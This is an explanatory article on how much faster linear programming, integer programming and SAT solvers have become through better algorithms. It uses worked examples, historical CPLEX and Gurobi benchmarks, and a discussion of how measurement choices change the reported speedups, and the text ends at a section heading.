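# Long-run speedups from algorithm research in solvers and compilers

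## What do solvers and compilers do, and how is their progress measured?

A solver is a program that takes a mathematical problem in a standard form and returns an answer, along with a proof that the answer is right or that no better one exists. A compiler turns source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code that a processor can run. Programmers have been improving both since the 1950s, and a fair number of the old versions still work. Running an old version and its successor on the same computer shows how much of the progress came from better software rather than faster chips. These tests cover several decades, which makes them a useful comparison for the much shorter record of machine learning algorithms.

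### Four small examples

Linear programming (LP) means maximizing or minimizing a linear function of continuous variables under linear constraints. ("Programming" here is an old word for planning.) Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y cupboards. Each table earns 3 units of profit and takes 2 days of work and 1 sheet of plywood. Each cupboard earns 2 units and takes 1 day and 3 sheets. With 7 days and 9 sheets available, the problem is to maximize 3x + 2y subject to 2x + y ≤ 7, x + 3y ≤ 9, and x, y ≥ 0. The allowed plans form a four-sided region, and a best plan is at one of its corners, x = 2.4 and y = 2.2, with a profit of 11.6. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner until no move improves the result. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the region instead.

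Integer programming (MILP, for mixed-integer linear programming) is linear programming in which some variables, such as the number of tables to make, must be whole numbers. This requirement makes the problem much harder. Rounding the LP answer to 2 tables and 2 cupboards gives a profit of 10, but 3 tables and 1 cupboard give 11. To prove that 11 is the best possible, a solver can use branch and bound. It starts from the LP answer of x = 2.4 tables and splits the problem into one with x ≥ 3 and another with x ≤ 2. With x ≥ 3, the LP answer is 3 tables and 1 cupboard, already whole numbers, with a profit of 11. With x ≤ 2, even fractional cupboards bring the profit only to about 10.7, so the solver can discard that branch and stop. On a large problem, the solver keeps splitting, and the tree of subproblems can reach hundreds of thousands of nodes.

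SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula over true/false variables can be made true. For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c) has three bracketed clauses, which must all be true. The first two clauses force b to be true whatever a is, and the third then forces c to be true. Setting b and c to true satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. If we add a fourth clause, (not b or not c), no assignment works. A SAT solver must also be able to prove this without trying every combination of values, because the number of combinations doubles with each new variable.

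In compiler optimization, the compiler changes a program so that it runs faster but gives the same result. For example, a loop might run 1,000 times and set a[i] to b[i] + k × m on each pass. If k and m stay constant, the compiler can move the multiplication ahead of the loop, so the program does it once instead of 1,000 times. If the processor has vector instructions, the compiler may also use them to do several of the additions at once.

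Most customers for these tools are industrial. LP became popular in the oil industry around the end of the 1950s. According to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012), the first successful uses of MILP, in the 1960s, included planning refinery investments at British Petroleum and choosing which coal mines Britain's National Coal Board should close. Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind CPLEX, one of the main commercial solvers, had earlier called integer programming the dominant application of LP in practice (Bixby, 2002, a paper otherwise about LP itself). Today's users include manufacturers, energy companies, banks and anyone with a large staff to schedule, according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Chip designers use SAT solvers to check circuits, and nearly everyone who writes software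 uses compilers.

### Getting old software to run

Old and new solvers can be compared by speed because the correct answer to a problem doesn't change. If the best profit was 11 in 1990, it is still 11 now, so two solvers that both finish must agree on it, and researchers can compare how long each took. Old test problems also remain usable. SAT researchers still use an input format from 1993, and integer programming researchers have shared a public library of problems, MIPLIB, since the early 1990s. To measure progress in compilers, researchers compile the same source code with an old and a new version and time the two resulting programs.

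Old solvers can be hard to find and run. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) likened their search for 20-year-old code to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege, a successful solver of 2003, seems to be lost, though compiled copies survive. A compiled copy of its rival BerkMin turned up in an old backup but would not run on any recent version of Linux. Several other solvers compiled only after the team edited their source code, and the 64-bit builds often crashed or solved fewer problems than the 32-bit ones.

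Licences can also make old commercial software hard to rerun. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, tried to reproduce results that SIP, an academic MILP solver, had achieved in 1998. A suitable machine still existed, but it had no compiler. SIP also depended on CPLEX 5.0, whose licences had expired years before and which its new owner, IBM, would not release. A former colleague at IBM eventually recompiled the code on a modern machine. The recompiled solver processed exactly as many nodes as in 1998 on 56 of the 59 test problems, which is good evidence that it ran the same algorithm.

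### The race

The algorithmic speedup is the old software's running time divided by the new software's on the same machine. The hardware speedup is the old software's running time on an old machine divided by its time on a new one. The total speedup is the product of the two. For example, if a problem took 1,000 seconds with the old software on the old machine, takes 50 seconds with the old software on today's machine, and takes 1 second with today's software on today's machine, then the hardware speedup is 20, the algorithmic speedup is 50, and the total is 1,000.

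In the SIP experiment, the measured hardware speedup was about 30 times between a 167 MHz workstation and a 3,333 MHz one. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found a neater test. CPLEX contains a routine for network flow problems that apparently did not change in two decades, since the old and new versions take identical numbers of steps on every problem. On 16 such problems, the old version ran about 20 times faster on an otherwise idle modern desktop than on an 870 MHz Pentium III. According to the times in their slides on the study, the newer version, which is just as fast on an idle machine, takes about twice as long when other work fills the remaining cores. The hardware speedup is then nearer 9, so even the simple half of the experiment depends on what else the computer is doing.

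The split between hardware and software is even less reliable. In the invented example above, suppose today's software would need 40 seconds on the old machine. Measured on that machine, the algorithmic speedup is only 25, which leaves a factor of 40 for hardware, though the total is still 1,000. The relative performance of real solvers also depends on the machine. Fichte and colleagues ran each solver on a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. The winner of the 2019 SAT Race solved the most problems on the new computer, but two other modern solvers solved more than it did on the old one. The researchers had no firm explanation, but they suspected heavy tuning for modern hardware, among other things.

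Old software cannot always use what a newer machine offers. A 32-bit program cannot use more than about 4 gigabytes of memory, so an old solver may fail on a huge problem however long it runs. 64-bit addressing raises that limit, but only for software that has been rewritten or at least recompiled to use it. Similarly, a program written for one processor core gains almost nothing from extra cores. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight threads and kept the fastest result, so their "algorithmic" speedup partly depends on hardware that the old solvers could not use. Fichte and colleagues instead limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory, about what an Intel machine had around 2002, which removes an advantage new solvers have in practice.

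Some of what looks like progress in solvers could be progress in compilers, because solvers are themselves compiled programs. A solver binary from 2001 contains none of the vector instructions introduced later, and it retains any inefficiencies left by the compilers of the time. Koch and colleagues thought this effect was small. In their network flow test, the 2019 build of the unchanged routine was no faster than the 2000 build, although one routine is weak evidence about a whole solver.

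### From a total factor to a yearly rate

Studies cover different spans of years, so comparing them requires a rate. If software becomes F times faster over n years, then:

- yearly rate = F^(1/n) − 1
- doubling time = n × ln 2 ÷ ln F

To go back the other way, F = (1 + yearly rate)^n = 2^(n ÷ doubling time).

Koch and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone made MILP solvers about 50 times faster in 20 years. This is an average speedup of about 22% a year, or a doubling in speed about every 3.5 years.

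Both conversions assume a constant pace, and comparing one old version with one new version cannot confirm that. They also make errors in the total factor look smaller. If the true factor had been 100 instead of 50, the yearly rate would have been 26% instead of 22%. Some published rates include hardware gains. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch report 63% a year for MILP over 15 years, but their total includes a factor of 30 from faster machines and another factor of 3 from running on several cores.

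### Choices that move the answer

Each test problem gives one speedup ratio, so the overall speedup across hundreds of problems depends a good deal on how the ratios are summarized. The table below gives made-up running times in seconds for two old solvers, P and Q, and a new one, all on the same machine with a time limit of one hour.

| Problem | Old solver P | Old solver Q | New solver | P ÷ new |
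|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 12 | 5 |
| C | 800 | over 3,600 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 3,000 | 600 | 30 | 100 |
| E | over 3,600 | 1,800 | 36 | over 100 |

Here is what those runs yield under different rules. Except in the last row, the comparison is between P and the new solver.

| Rule | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the ratios, problems A to D | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios, A to D | 32 |
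| Total old time ÷ total new time, A to D | 46 |
| Geometric mean, B to D (easy problem dropped) | 22 |
| Geometric mean, all five, unsolved runs counted at the one-hour limit | 16 |
| The same with a ten-minute limit | 7.6 |
| The same with a 24-hour limit, if P still fails on E | 30 |
| One-hour limit, unsolved runs counted at ten times the limit | 25 |
| 24-hour limit, ten times the limit, easy problem dropped | 124 |
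| Geometric mean, all five, faster of P and Q on each problem | 8.3 |

Spread over 20 years, the lowest and highest of these come to 11% and 27% a year.

The geometric mean of n ratios is the n-th root of their product. In an arithmetic mean, one very large ratio can dominate the result, as D does here. An arithmetic mean can also show progress where there is none. If one problem becomes ten times faster and another ten times slower, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is about 5, while the geometric mean is 1. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University, who runs the best-known public solver benchmarks, uses a shifted geometric mean of running times. It adds a constant to every time before multiplying and subtracts it after taking the root, so that the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds has little effect. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) reports time limits of one, two or three hours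 for his tests, depending on the problem set.

There is no good way to account for problems that a solver fails to solve. Leaving them out favours the weaker solver. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch illustrate this with an extreme example, a solver that only checks whether setting every variable to zero is a valid answer to a problem with nothing to optimize. No other solver can beat it on the few problems it solves. Counting a failed run at the time limit makes the speedup ratio a lower bound that rises with the limit. PAR-10, a score that counts each unsolved problem as ten times the time limit, raises the ratio further, by an amount unrelated to the solver's performance. In the data of Koch and colleagues, changing only the limit and the penalty changed the result by a factor of more than 200.

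The choice of test problems also affects the measured speedup. Problems that both versions finish in a second or two pull the average speedup towards 1, so dropping them raises it. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set includes a problem only if at least one of the modern solvers tested can finish it within four hours and at least half of them need ten seconds or more. This excludes problems that none of the modern solvers can finish but keeps those that only the modern ones can, which biases comparisons in favour of newer solvers.

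The measured speedup also depends on which solvers are compared. Progress in a single product is easier to explain, but a user in 2001 could have bought whichever solver handled the job best. When Koch, Martin and Pfetsch compared the three leading MILP solvers of around 2010, their averages were nearly equal, but on particular problems the gap exceeded a factor of 1,000. Some comparisons therefore use a virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver that always picks the fastest available code for each problem. In the made-up table, this roughly halves the speedup, from 16 to 8.3, because Q beat P on B, D and E, and on D by a factor of five. It can also change the conclusion. Fichte and colleagues found that modern SAT solvers on the 1999 computer generally beat old solvers on the 2019 one when compared singly, but the two virtual best solvers tied. Bixby does something similar within one product,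 taking the fastest of three LP algorithms for each problem, and concedes that the legitimacy of this is debatable.

Tuning is harder to correct for. Developers test on the public libraries, so default settings gradually shift towards what works well there, but the developers of a 2001 solver could not have tuned it to a library from 2017. Huang and colleagues call this "the elephant in the room", and cite work in which an old version of CPLEX reached top performance on public benchmarks once developers had tuned its settings to them. A comparison at default settings would count that gain as an improvement in algorithms.

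A speedup measured on a single problem depends partly on chance. Lodi and Tramontani's *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (2013) describes how reordering a problem's rows or columns can sharply change a solver's running time, even though the problem is mathematically the same. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch estimate that detecting the smaller improvements takes several hundred problems or more.

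## How much faster did linear programming become?

The best-known estimate is that better software alone made LP solvers roughly a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001. A later study with a more careful design found a further ninefold speedup over the next two decades. Most of the gain came from the simplex method, its dual form and the barrier method. Commercial solvers have recently added first-order methods, which are somewhat less accurate but run well on graphics processors.

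### The simplex method and its dual

The workshop problem from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. The aim was to maximize the profit, 3x + 2y, from making x tables and y cupboards with 7 days of work and 9 sheets of plywood. The simplex method starts at a corner of the region of allowed plans, here the plan of making nothing. A table adds 3 units of profit and a cupboard adds 2, so the method first adds tables until the days run out, at 3.5 tables and a profit of 10.5. It then swaps some tables for cupboards. Each cupboard earns 2 units but takes a day that could have produced half a table, worth 1.5 units, so the profit rises by 0.5 per cupboard. The plywood runs out at 2.4 tables and 2.2 cupboards, for a profit of 11.6.

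The method checks that no further move helps by putting a price on each resource. If a day of work is worth 1.4 units and a sheet of plywood 0.2, the resources in a table are worth exactly 3 and those in a cupboard exactly 2. Neither product earns more than its resources are worth. The whole stock is worth 7 × 1.4 + 9 × 0.2 = 11.6, so no plan can earn more than that. Finding prices that meet this condition and minimize the total value of the stock is itself a linear program, called the dual, and that minimum equals the maximum profit.

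The lecture slides *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)* (Borndörfer and Grötschel, 2012) describe each corner of the region by a "basis", a square block of columns from the table of constraints. The solver moves to the next corner by swapping one column of the basis for another. To choose the swap, it has to solve systems of linear equations with as many equations as there are constraints. The running time is the number of swaps multiplied by the average time per swap, and developers have worked to reduce both.

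The dual simplex method starts from valid prices and a plan with more profit than the constraints allow. For example, pricing work at 2 and plywood at 0 covers the profit on both products. The matching plan is to make 7 cupboards for a profit of 14, but that takes 21 sheets of plywood, more than are available. One step replaces some cupboards with tables until the plywood suffices, and the result is again 2.4 tables and 2.2 cupboards. The profit falls or stays the same at each step, and the first plan that breaks no constraint is the best one.

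This is very useful in integer programming. When branch and bound adds the constraint x ≥ 3, the old prices remain valid and only the plan needs repair. One more step gives 3 tables and 1 cupboard. The dual simplex method dates from 1954, but according to AMPL's *The Evolution of Computationally Practical Linear Programming*, it was long considered a curiosity before it became the preferred method in LP solvers.

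### The barrier method

The barrier method stays inside the region by adding a penalty for approaching its edges. For the workshop, it maximizes

3x + 2y + μ × [ln x + ln y + ln(7 − 2x − y) + ln(9 − x − 3y)]

Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the plan approaches one of the four limits. When μ is large, the best point is well inside the region. As the solver shrinks μ, that point moves towards the best corner:

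| μ | Tables | Cupboards | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.36 | 10.18 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.03 | 11.41 |
| 0.01 | 2.41 | 2.18 | 11.58 |

With four limits, the profit at each of these points is at most 4μ below the best possible, so the solver can stop once 4μ is small enough. In practice, it takes only a step or so of Newton's method towards each point before reducing μ and moving on to the next.

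Each step requires solving a large system of linear equations that involves every constraint at once. Barrier methods therefore take few steps, but each one takes a long time. An extreme case is zib03, a problem with 29 million variables that became public in 2008. Koch and colleagues recount that no solver of the time could handle it. In 2009 Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX's barrier method in 139 days, taking only about 60 steps of 56 hours each.

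The barrier method stops just short of the best corner. A procedure called crossover then moves to a corner, which branch and bound needs to continue with the dual simplex method. Crossover can be slow. Koch and colleagues first obtained an optimal corner for zib03 in 2021, twelve years after Bliek's run.

### What made these methods faster

Presolve simplifies a problem before the main algorithm starts. Suppose the workshop also had a rule that it could make at most 5 tables. Seven days of work allow only 3.5 tables, so presolve deletes the rule. Large models, often generated automatically from databases, contain many such redundant constraints, along with variables that can take only one value. Removing one of these constraints or variables often exposes another that presolve can remove.

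Sparse linear algebra avoids calculations with zeros. LAU2, a model from the late 1980s for assigning aircraft to flights, has 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. A full table of its coefficients would have nearly 30 million entries, but only 101,377, about 0.3%, are nonzero. Solving the equations makes some of the zeros nonzero, and the order in which the solver eliminates variables determines how many.

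According to Bixby's (2022) slides on the history of the subject, *Linear Programming*, a better ordering made the CPLEX barrier code 3 to 4 times faster in the early to mid-1990s. The new code was about 40 times faster than OSL, a rival product that the airlines used, but a factor of 3 to 4 of that speedup came from newer hardware and a factor of 4 to 5 from running on eight processors.

The largest single improvement was probably in the pivoting rule, which chooses the next swap. Dantzig's original rule takes the variable with the highest gain per unit. This depends on the choice of units, since counting tables in dozens would multiply their gain per unit by twelve. The steepest-edge rule takes the direction with the highest gain per unit of distance. It takes more computation per step but usually needs far fewer steps.

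LAU2 was a hard test of these rules. CPLEX 1.0 ran on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer and did not get past the first phase, the search for any allowed plan at all. The model is highly degenerate, which means that many swaps change the basis without improving the plan. Bixby gives these later times, all with CPLEX 3.0 on the same workstation:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex, partial pricing (checks only some variables at each step) | 27,765 |
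| Dual simplex, Dantzig's rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest edge | 273 |

The slowest and fastest methods in the same version of the same product differ in speed by a factor of about 100. Most of this difference comes from working on the dual, and the better rule then gives a further ninefold speedup.

The ranking is different on other problems. On an airline crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and 1.3 million variables, Bixby's recent times are 416 seconds for dual simplex, 93 for primal simplex and 26 for barrier. Sifting, which solves the problem with a small subset of the variables and then adds any others that would improve the result, was fastest at 12 seconds. Many solvers now run several methods at once and keep the first answer, so part of the progress in LP comes from having more methods.

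### The thousandfold estimate

Bixby (2002) reported in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* that, since 1987, algorithms had made linear programming about a thousand times faster and machines had contributed another factor of a thousand. With both gains, a model that once took a year to solve would take less than 30 seconds. Bixby was an expert in the field, but he was also measuring his own product, CPLEX, and worked for ILOG, which owned it at the time.

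The estimate combines several comparisons. Grötschel (2004), in *OR on OR*, a conference talk, reproduced Bixby's figures:

| Old software | New software | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| XMP, an earlier code | CPLEX 1.0 | 4.7 |
| CPLEX 1.0 | CPLEX 5.0 | 22 |
| CPLEX 5.0 | CPLEX 7.1 | 3.7 |
| XMP | CPLEX 7.1 | 960 |

The first three factors multiply to about 383, well short of 960. The comparisons may have used different problems, which would explain the gap, but Grötschel does not address it in his slides. Moving from a Sun 3/50 workstation to a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 gave a hardware speedup of 800. "Three orders of magnitude" is a fair rounding of both 800 and 960, but the algorithmic speedup could be smaller by a factor of 2.5. Grötschel also gave the solution time for the year-long model as less than 10 seconds. The 30-second figure fits better, because a year is about a million times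 as long.

Other totals are higher because they compare the primal simplex method of 1988 with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier on each problem. Another of Grötschel's slides, also based on Bixby's work, uses this rule and gives a factor of 2,360 for 1988 to 2000. By 2004 the same rule gave Bixby a factor of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from machines, about 5.3 million altogether. This total is sometimes reported as the gain from algorithms alone. *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)*, from Gurobi, a solver company that Bixby co-founded in 2008, claims that LP algorithms became five million times faster between 1988 and 2004. On Bixby's figures, that exaggerates the algorithmic gain by a factor of 1,600.

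The improvement was much smaller for an ordinary model late in this period. Koch and colleagues report that Bixby's 2002 paper found a geometric mean speedup of 2.3 across 677 models between 1997 and 2001. For models with more than 500,000 constraints, the speedup was over 20, which might have let some companies solve very large problems for the first time.

### One model and the 43 million

The most famous number in the subject comes from a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, which Bixby ran with three versions of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The oldest version took almost a month, long enough for him to report on it from several conferences. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, dates the start to 13 November 2002 in Houston. The run had reached 8 days when he was in Berlin, 15 in Dagstuhl and 19 in Amsterdam.

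| Version | Time | Speedup since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

All three runs used the same machine, so the speedup came entirely from software. According to Bixby's 2015 slides, the algorithm was Dantzig's primal simplex method, which dates from 1947. If all three runs used it, the whole speedup came from better versions of that method, with no contribution from the dual or barrier methods.

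*Designing a Digital Future*, a report to the US president by his council of science advisers, gives a much larger number. In a passage that brianpeiris reposted in *Algorithms Rule Performance*, the council credits Grötschel with an observation about "a benchmark production planning model". Solving the model would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. The council attributes a factor of about 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

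This is almost certainly Bixby's model. The type of problem, the two years and the final solution time of one minute all match, and so does the arithmetic: 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is 81.6 years, and 43,500 multiplied by 1,000 is 43.5 million. The 82 years is therefore not an observed time but a measured run of about a month multiplied by a round estimate of how much slower a 1988 computer would have been. A real computer of the time might not have been able to solve the model at all, because the values of its 1.58 million variables take up about 13 megabytes and the Sun 3/50 in Bixby's hardware comparison had 4 megabytes of memory.

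The 43,500-fold algorithmic speedup was measured on only one problem. It shows that software gains of this size can happen, but it is little evidence of how often they do. Speakers also tend to choose striking examples. Solving the production-planning model became about 90 times faster between 1997 and 2003, while the average speedup across Bixby's 677 models, over a period two years shorter, was a factor of 2.3.

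When the progress occurred can also depend on the model. Bixby (2009), in *Real Time Applications*, reports solution times for the LP at the start of a next-day planning problem. CPLEX 1.0 took more than 40 hours with primal simplex. In 1994, CPLEX 3.0 took 18 minutes with dual simplex, and ten years later CPLEX 9.0 still took 12. Nearly all of the gain on this problem came before 1994, whereas solving the production-planning model became 90 times faster after 1997.

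### Ninefold from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues compared two groups of solvers on multiple problems, which avoided the weaknesses of relying on a single model or product. The old group was CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and MOSEK 3.2, three commercial solvers released between 2000 and 2003. The new group, from 2017 to 2020, had later versions of all three (CPLEX 12.10, Xpress 8.11 and MOSEK 8.1) plus Gurobi 9.0 and COPT 1.4. For each problem they took the fastest time in each group, so they were comparing two virtual best solvers. Both groups ran at default settings on a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7-9700K processor and 64 gigabytes of memory.

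The test problems came mainly from Mittelmann's public LP benchmarks. The team added LP versions of MIPLIB 2017 problems, which drop the whole-number requirement, and three large models from their own energy research that had never appeared in a benchmark. They excluded any problem that the old group solved in under 10 seconds or the new group in under one second. Both groups solved 56 of the remaining 60 problems within 24 hours. On those 56, the new group was about nine times faster, measured by shifted geometric mean.

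A ninefold gain over 20 years is about 12% a year. Integer programming gained about fiftyfold over the same period. To measure the hardware gain, the team supplemented the network-flow test by running the old CPLEX barrier method on 33 LPs on both a Pentium III and the i7. The i7 was 21 times faster on average, and 16 to 47 times faster on individual problems. Rounding the average to 20 and multiplying by nine gives a total speedup of about 180 times.

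The ninefold figure could be too high or too low. Problems usually enter a benchmark because existing solvers struggle with them, and the authors think this favours the new group. The new group also had extra processor cores. But the average leaves out the four problems that the old group couldn't finish in a day, where the speedup may have been larger.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from careful engineering. Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress in LP as "quite limited". They credit better presolve, faster numerical subroutines, parallel barrier methods, and techniques that exploit hypersparsity, where even the intermediate results are mostly zeros. Often no individual algorithm in a given solver had become faster, but the fastest option in 2020 beat the fastest option in 2001. Bixby sees no significant algorithmic improvement between 2004 and about 2015, then a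 speedup of about three times for simplex methods on large models by 2022.

Speed was also less of a barrier in LP than in integer programming. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers could solve almost every LP that the new ones could. The exceptions were mostly enormous problems that became solvable with 64-bit software. The largest practical LP in the Xpress collection has more than 200 million variables. Xpress can solve it in about an hour and a half, which no off-the-shelf system could have done in 2001.

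### First-order methods and graphics processors

As far as Koch and colleagues knew in 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits large blocks of numbers. The simplex method suits GPUs poorly because each swap depends on the one before. More of the barrier method's work can be done in parallel, but its sparse systems of equations are irregular and solving them involves long chains of dependent steps.

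First-order methods avoid solving equations. The main one for LP is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, or PDHG. PDLP, which Google researchers published in 2021, made it practical by adding presolve, rescaling and well-timed restarts. Later versions such as cuPDLP run on GPUs.

PDHG keeps both a plan x and a list of resource prices p, and improves them in turn. If A is the table of resource needs, b the available amounts and c the profits, one iteration is:

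- new x = x + τ × (c − Aᵀp), with negative values set to zero
- new p = p + σ × (A × (2 × new x − x) − b), with negative values set to zero

The first line increases production of any product that earns more than its resources cost at current prices. The second line raises the price of any resource in short supply and lowers the price of any left over. It calculates demand at a point slightly beyond the new plan, which prevents the plan and prices from cycling. The step sizes τ and σ must be small enough for the process to converge.

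In the workshop example, both step sizes are 1/4, and the method starts with no products and zero prices. After the first iteration, the plan is 0.75 tables and 0.5 cupboards. There is plenty of everything, so both prices stay at zero. The third iteration reaches 2.25 tables and 1.5 cupboards. Its look-ahead point is 3 tables and 2 cupboards, which would need 8 days of work when only 7 are available, so the price of a day rises to 0.25. After ten iterations, the plan is 2.61 tables and 1.89 cupboards, which is close to the best plan but still needs 7.12 days of work.

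The only heavy computations are two multiplications, one by A and one by its transpose. A GPU can calculate thousands of entries of each result at the same time. The only large object in memory is A, whereas the barrier method also has to store the filled-in version of its equations, which can be many times larger.

PDHG's disadvantage is that it progresses slowly near the end. Once it is close to the answer in the workshop problem, each further correct digit takes about 36 iterations, whereas the simplex method reached the exact answer in two moves. Badly scaled industrial problems can need many thousands of iterations. Users therefore often stop PDHG at a looser tolerance than they would accept from a barrier method, and Gurobi recommends it especially for extremely large LPs where a low-accuracy solution is enough.

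Some users can accept a plan that exceeds its budget by 0.01%, particularly if their forecasts are less accurate than that. But branch and bound usually needs an exact corner, and crossover from a rough answer may take longer than PDHG did. Differences in accuracy also make progress harder to measure. The comparisons described so far were between solvers that gave essentially the same answer, but a PDHG run that stops early has solved an easier problem. A fair comparison with the barrier method would use the same tolerance for both and include crossover time if the user needs a corner.

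### Gurobi's latest versions

Gurobi introduced PDHG, with GPU support, in version 13.0 on 18 November 2025. For LP in general, Gurobi (2025) claimed that version 13.0 was 0.6% faster than version 12.0 on models that take more than a second, and 3.9% faster on those that take more than 100 seconds. Gurobi (2024) claimed speedups in version 12.0 of 2.2% for the barrier method and 4.4% for dual simplex.

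Version 14.0 is a much larger step, if the company's figures hold up. It came out in November 2026, according to a Gurobi press release. Gurobi's *What's New* lists average speedups over version 13.0 of 24% for dual simplex, 22% for the barrier method and 23% for concurrent LP, which runs several methods at once. PDHG became 74% faster on ordinary processors than the previous year's PDHG, but that doesn't show whether it now beats the barrier method.

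Gurobi measured all of these figures on its own library of customer models. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests, and the categories changed between releases. Taken at face value, gains of 0.6% and then 23% made LP about 24% faster in two years, or 11% a year. That is close to the average rate that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020, although nearly all of the gain came in the second release.

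## How much faster did integer programming become?

Branch and bound solves a linear program at every node of its tree, so integer programming benefited from all the progress in linear programming. Developers also found ways to make the trees much smaller. The fiftyfold speedup from 2001 to 2020 covers only problems that both old and new solvers could finish. For 1991 to 2007, published estimates of the speedup range from 68-fold to more than 29,000-fold, although they appear to come from the same test.

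### How branch and bound can fail

The workshop problem needed only one split, but other problems that look just as easy can need millions. Suppose a lorry can carry 21 tonnes and we have 21 identical crates that weigh 2 tonnes each. Ten crates fit, with a tonne to spare. The model has one variable per crate, which is 1 if the crate goes on the lorry and 0 if it stays behind. The LP allows fractions, so its solution puts ten and a half crates on the lorry.

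The solver first branches on the half-loaded crate. Whether that crate goes on the lorry or stays behind, the LP solution includes half of a different crate and again totals ten and a half. The solver can close a node only when it has put 11 crates on the lorry, which exceeds the weight limit, or left 11 behind, which leaves at most ten to load. Proving that ten is the maximum takes 1,410,863 nodes. With 41 crates and a 41-tonne limit, it takes over a trillion.

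A faster computer helps little, because adding two crates and two tonnes to the problem makes the tree almost four times larger. Small changes to the method help much more. A solver that detects the symmetry between the crates can require them to be loaded in a fixed order, which leaves a few dozen nodes at most. It can also divide the weight limit by two, which shows that the number of crates is at most 10.5, and therefore at most 10. The first LP then gives the right answer, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

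### Cutting planes, presolve and heuristics

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out some fractional plans but no whole-number ones. In the workshop, the limits are 2x + y ≤ 7 for work and x + 3y ≤ 9 for plywood. Adding 0.4 times the work limit to 0.2 times the plywood limit gives x + y ≤ 4.6. The workshop makes a whole number of pieces, so x + y ≤ 4. The old LP answer of 2.4 tables and 2.2 cupboards violates this constraint. With the cut in place, the best LP plan is 3 tables and 1 cupboard, which is also the best whole-number plan. Ralph Gomory developed a general method for generating such cuts in the late 1950s. A large model may need hundreds of them, and each one makes the LP bigger, so solvers have to add cuts selectively.

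Presolve can do more in integer programming than in LP, because it can use the whole-number requirement. Bixby gives an example in his 2015 slides. In essence, the task is to maximize x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are whole numbers and may be negative. The LP value is 0.5, and branching never lowers it, because each time one variable moves down, the other moves up. Presolve can avoid this by using the fact that 2x + 2y is even, so it can't be more than 0. Bixby found this flaw in a customer's model with just 44 constraints and 51 variables. After 1.4 days and 32 million nodes, neither the best solution nor the bound had changed.

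Presolve also tightens constraints that are correct but loose. Suppose a depot costs 900 to open and can send up to 10 units to each of three customers. A modeller might write x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 30y, where y is 1 if the depot is open. If only one customer orders, for 10 units, the LP sets y to one third, which gives an opening cost of 300. The three constraints x₁ ≤ 10y, x₂ ≤ 10y and x₃ ≤ 10y allow the same whole-number plans but force y to 1 in the LP, which gives the full cost of 900.

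Heuristics look for a good whole-number plan without proving that it is the best. The simplest ones round the LP answer and repair any constraints this violates. A more elaborate one, RINS, fixes every variable that has the same value in the best plan so far and the LP answer, then solves the much smaller problem that remains. Finding a good plan early lets the solver discard every node whose LP value is no better.

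These techniques often help one another. Suppose the workshop could also make shelves, which take 1 day and 1 sheet of plywood and earn 1 unit. At the LP's prices of 1.4 for a day and 0.2 for a sheet, a shelf uses resources worth 1.6, which is 0.6 more than it earns, so any plan that includes one can earn at most 11.6 − 0.6 = 11. The solver can therefore delete shelves from the problem if a heuristic has already found the plan worth 11, but not if the best plan so far is the rounded one worth 10. Deleting a variable may also let presolve remove a constraint, which makes every later LP smaller.

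Koch and colleagues give node counts for a few problems that an old solver ran on a Pentium III and a new one on a modern desktop. The speedups include a factor of about 20 from hardware:

| Problem | Nodes, old solver | Nodes, new solver | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 209 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 935 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 13,700 |
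| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 43,725 |

On mas76, the new software shrank the search tree by only about half and contributed a speedup of roughly 3 times. On neos1171737, it eliminated the tree and contributed a speedup of about 2,000 times. The new software was also about ten times faster on air05, even though the tree grew slightly, because it processed each node more quickly.

### Turning components off

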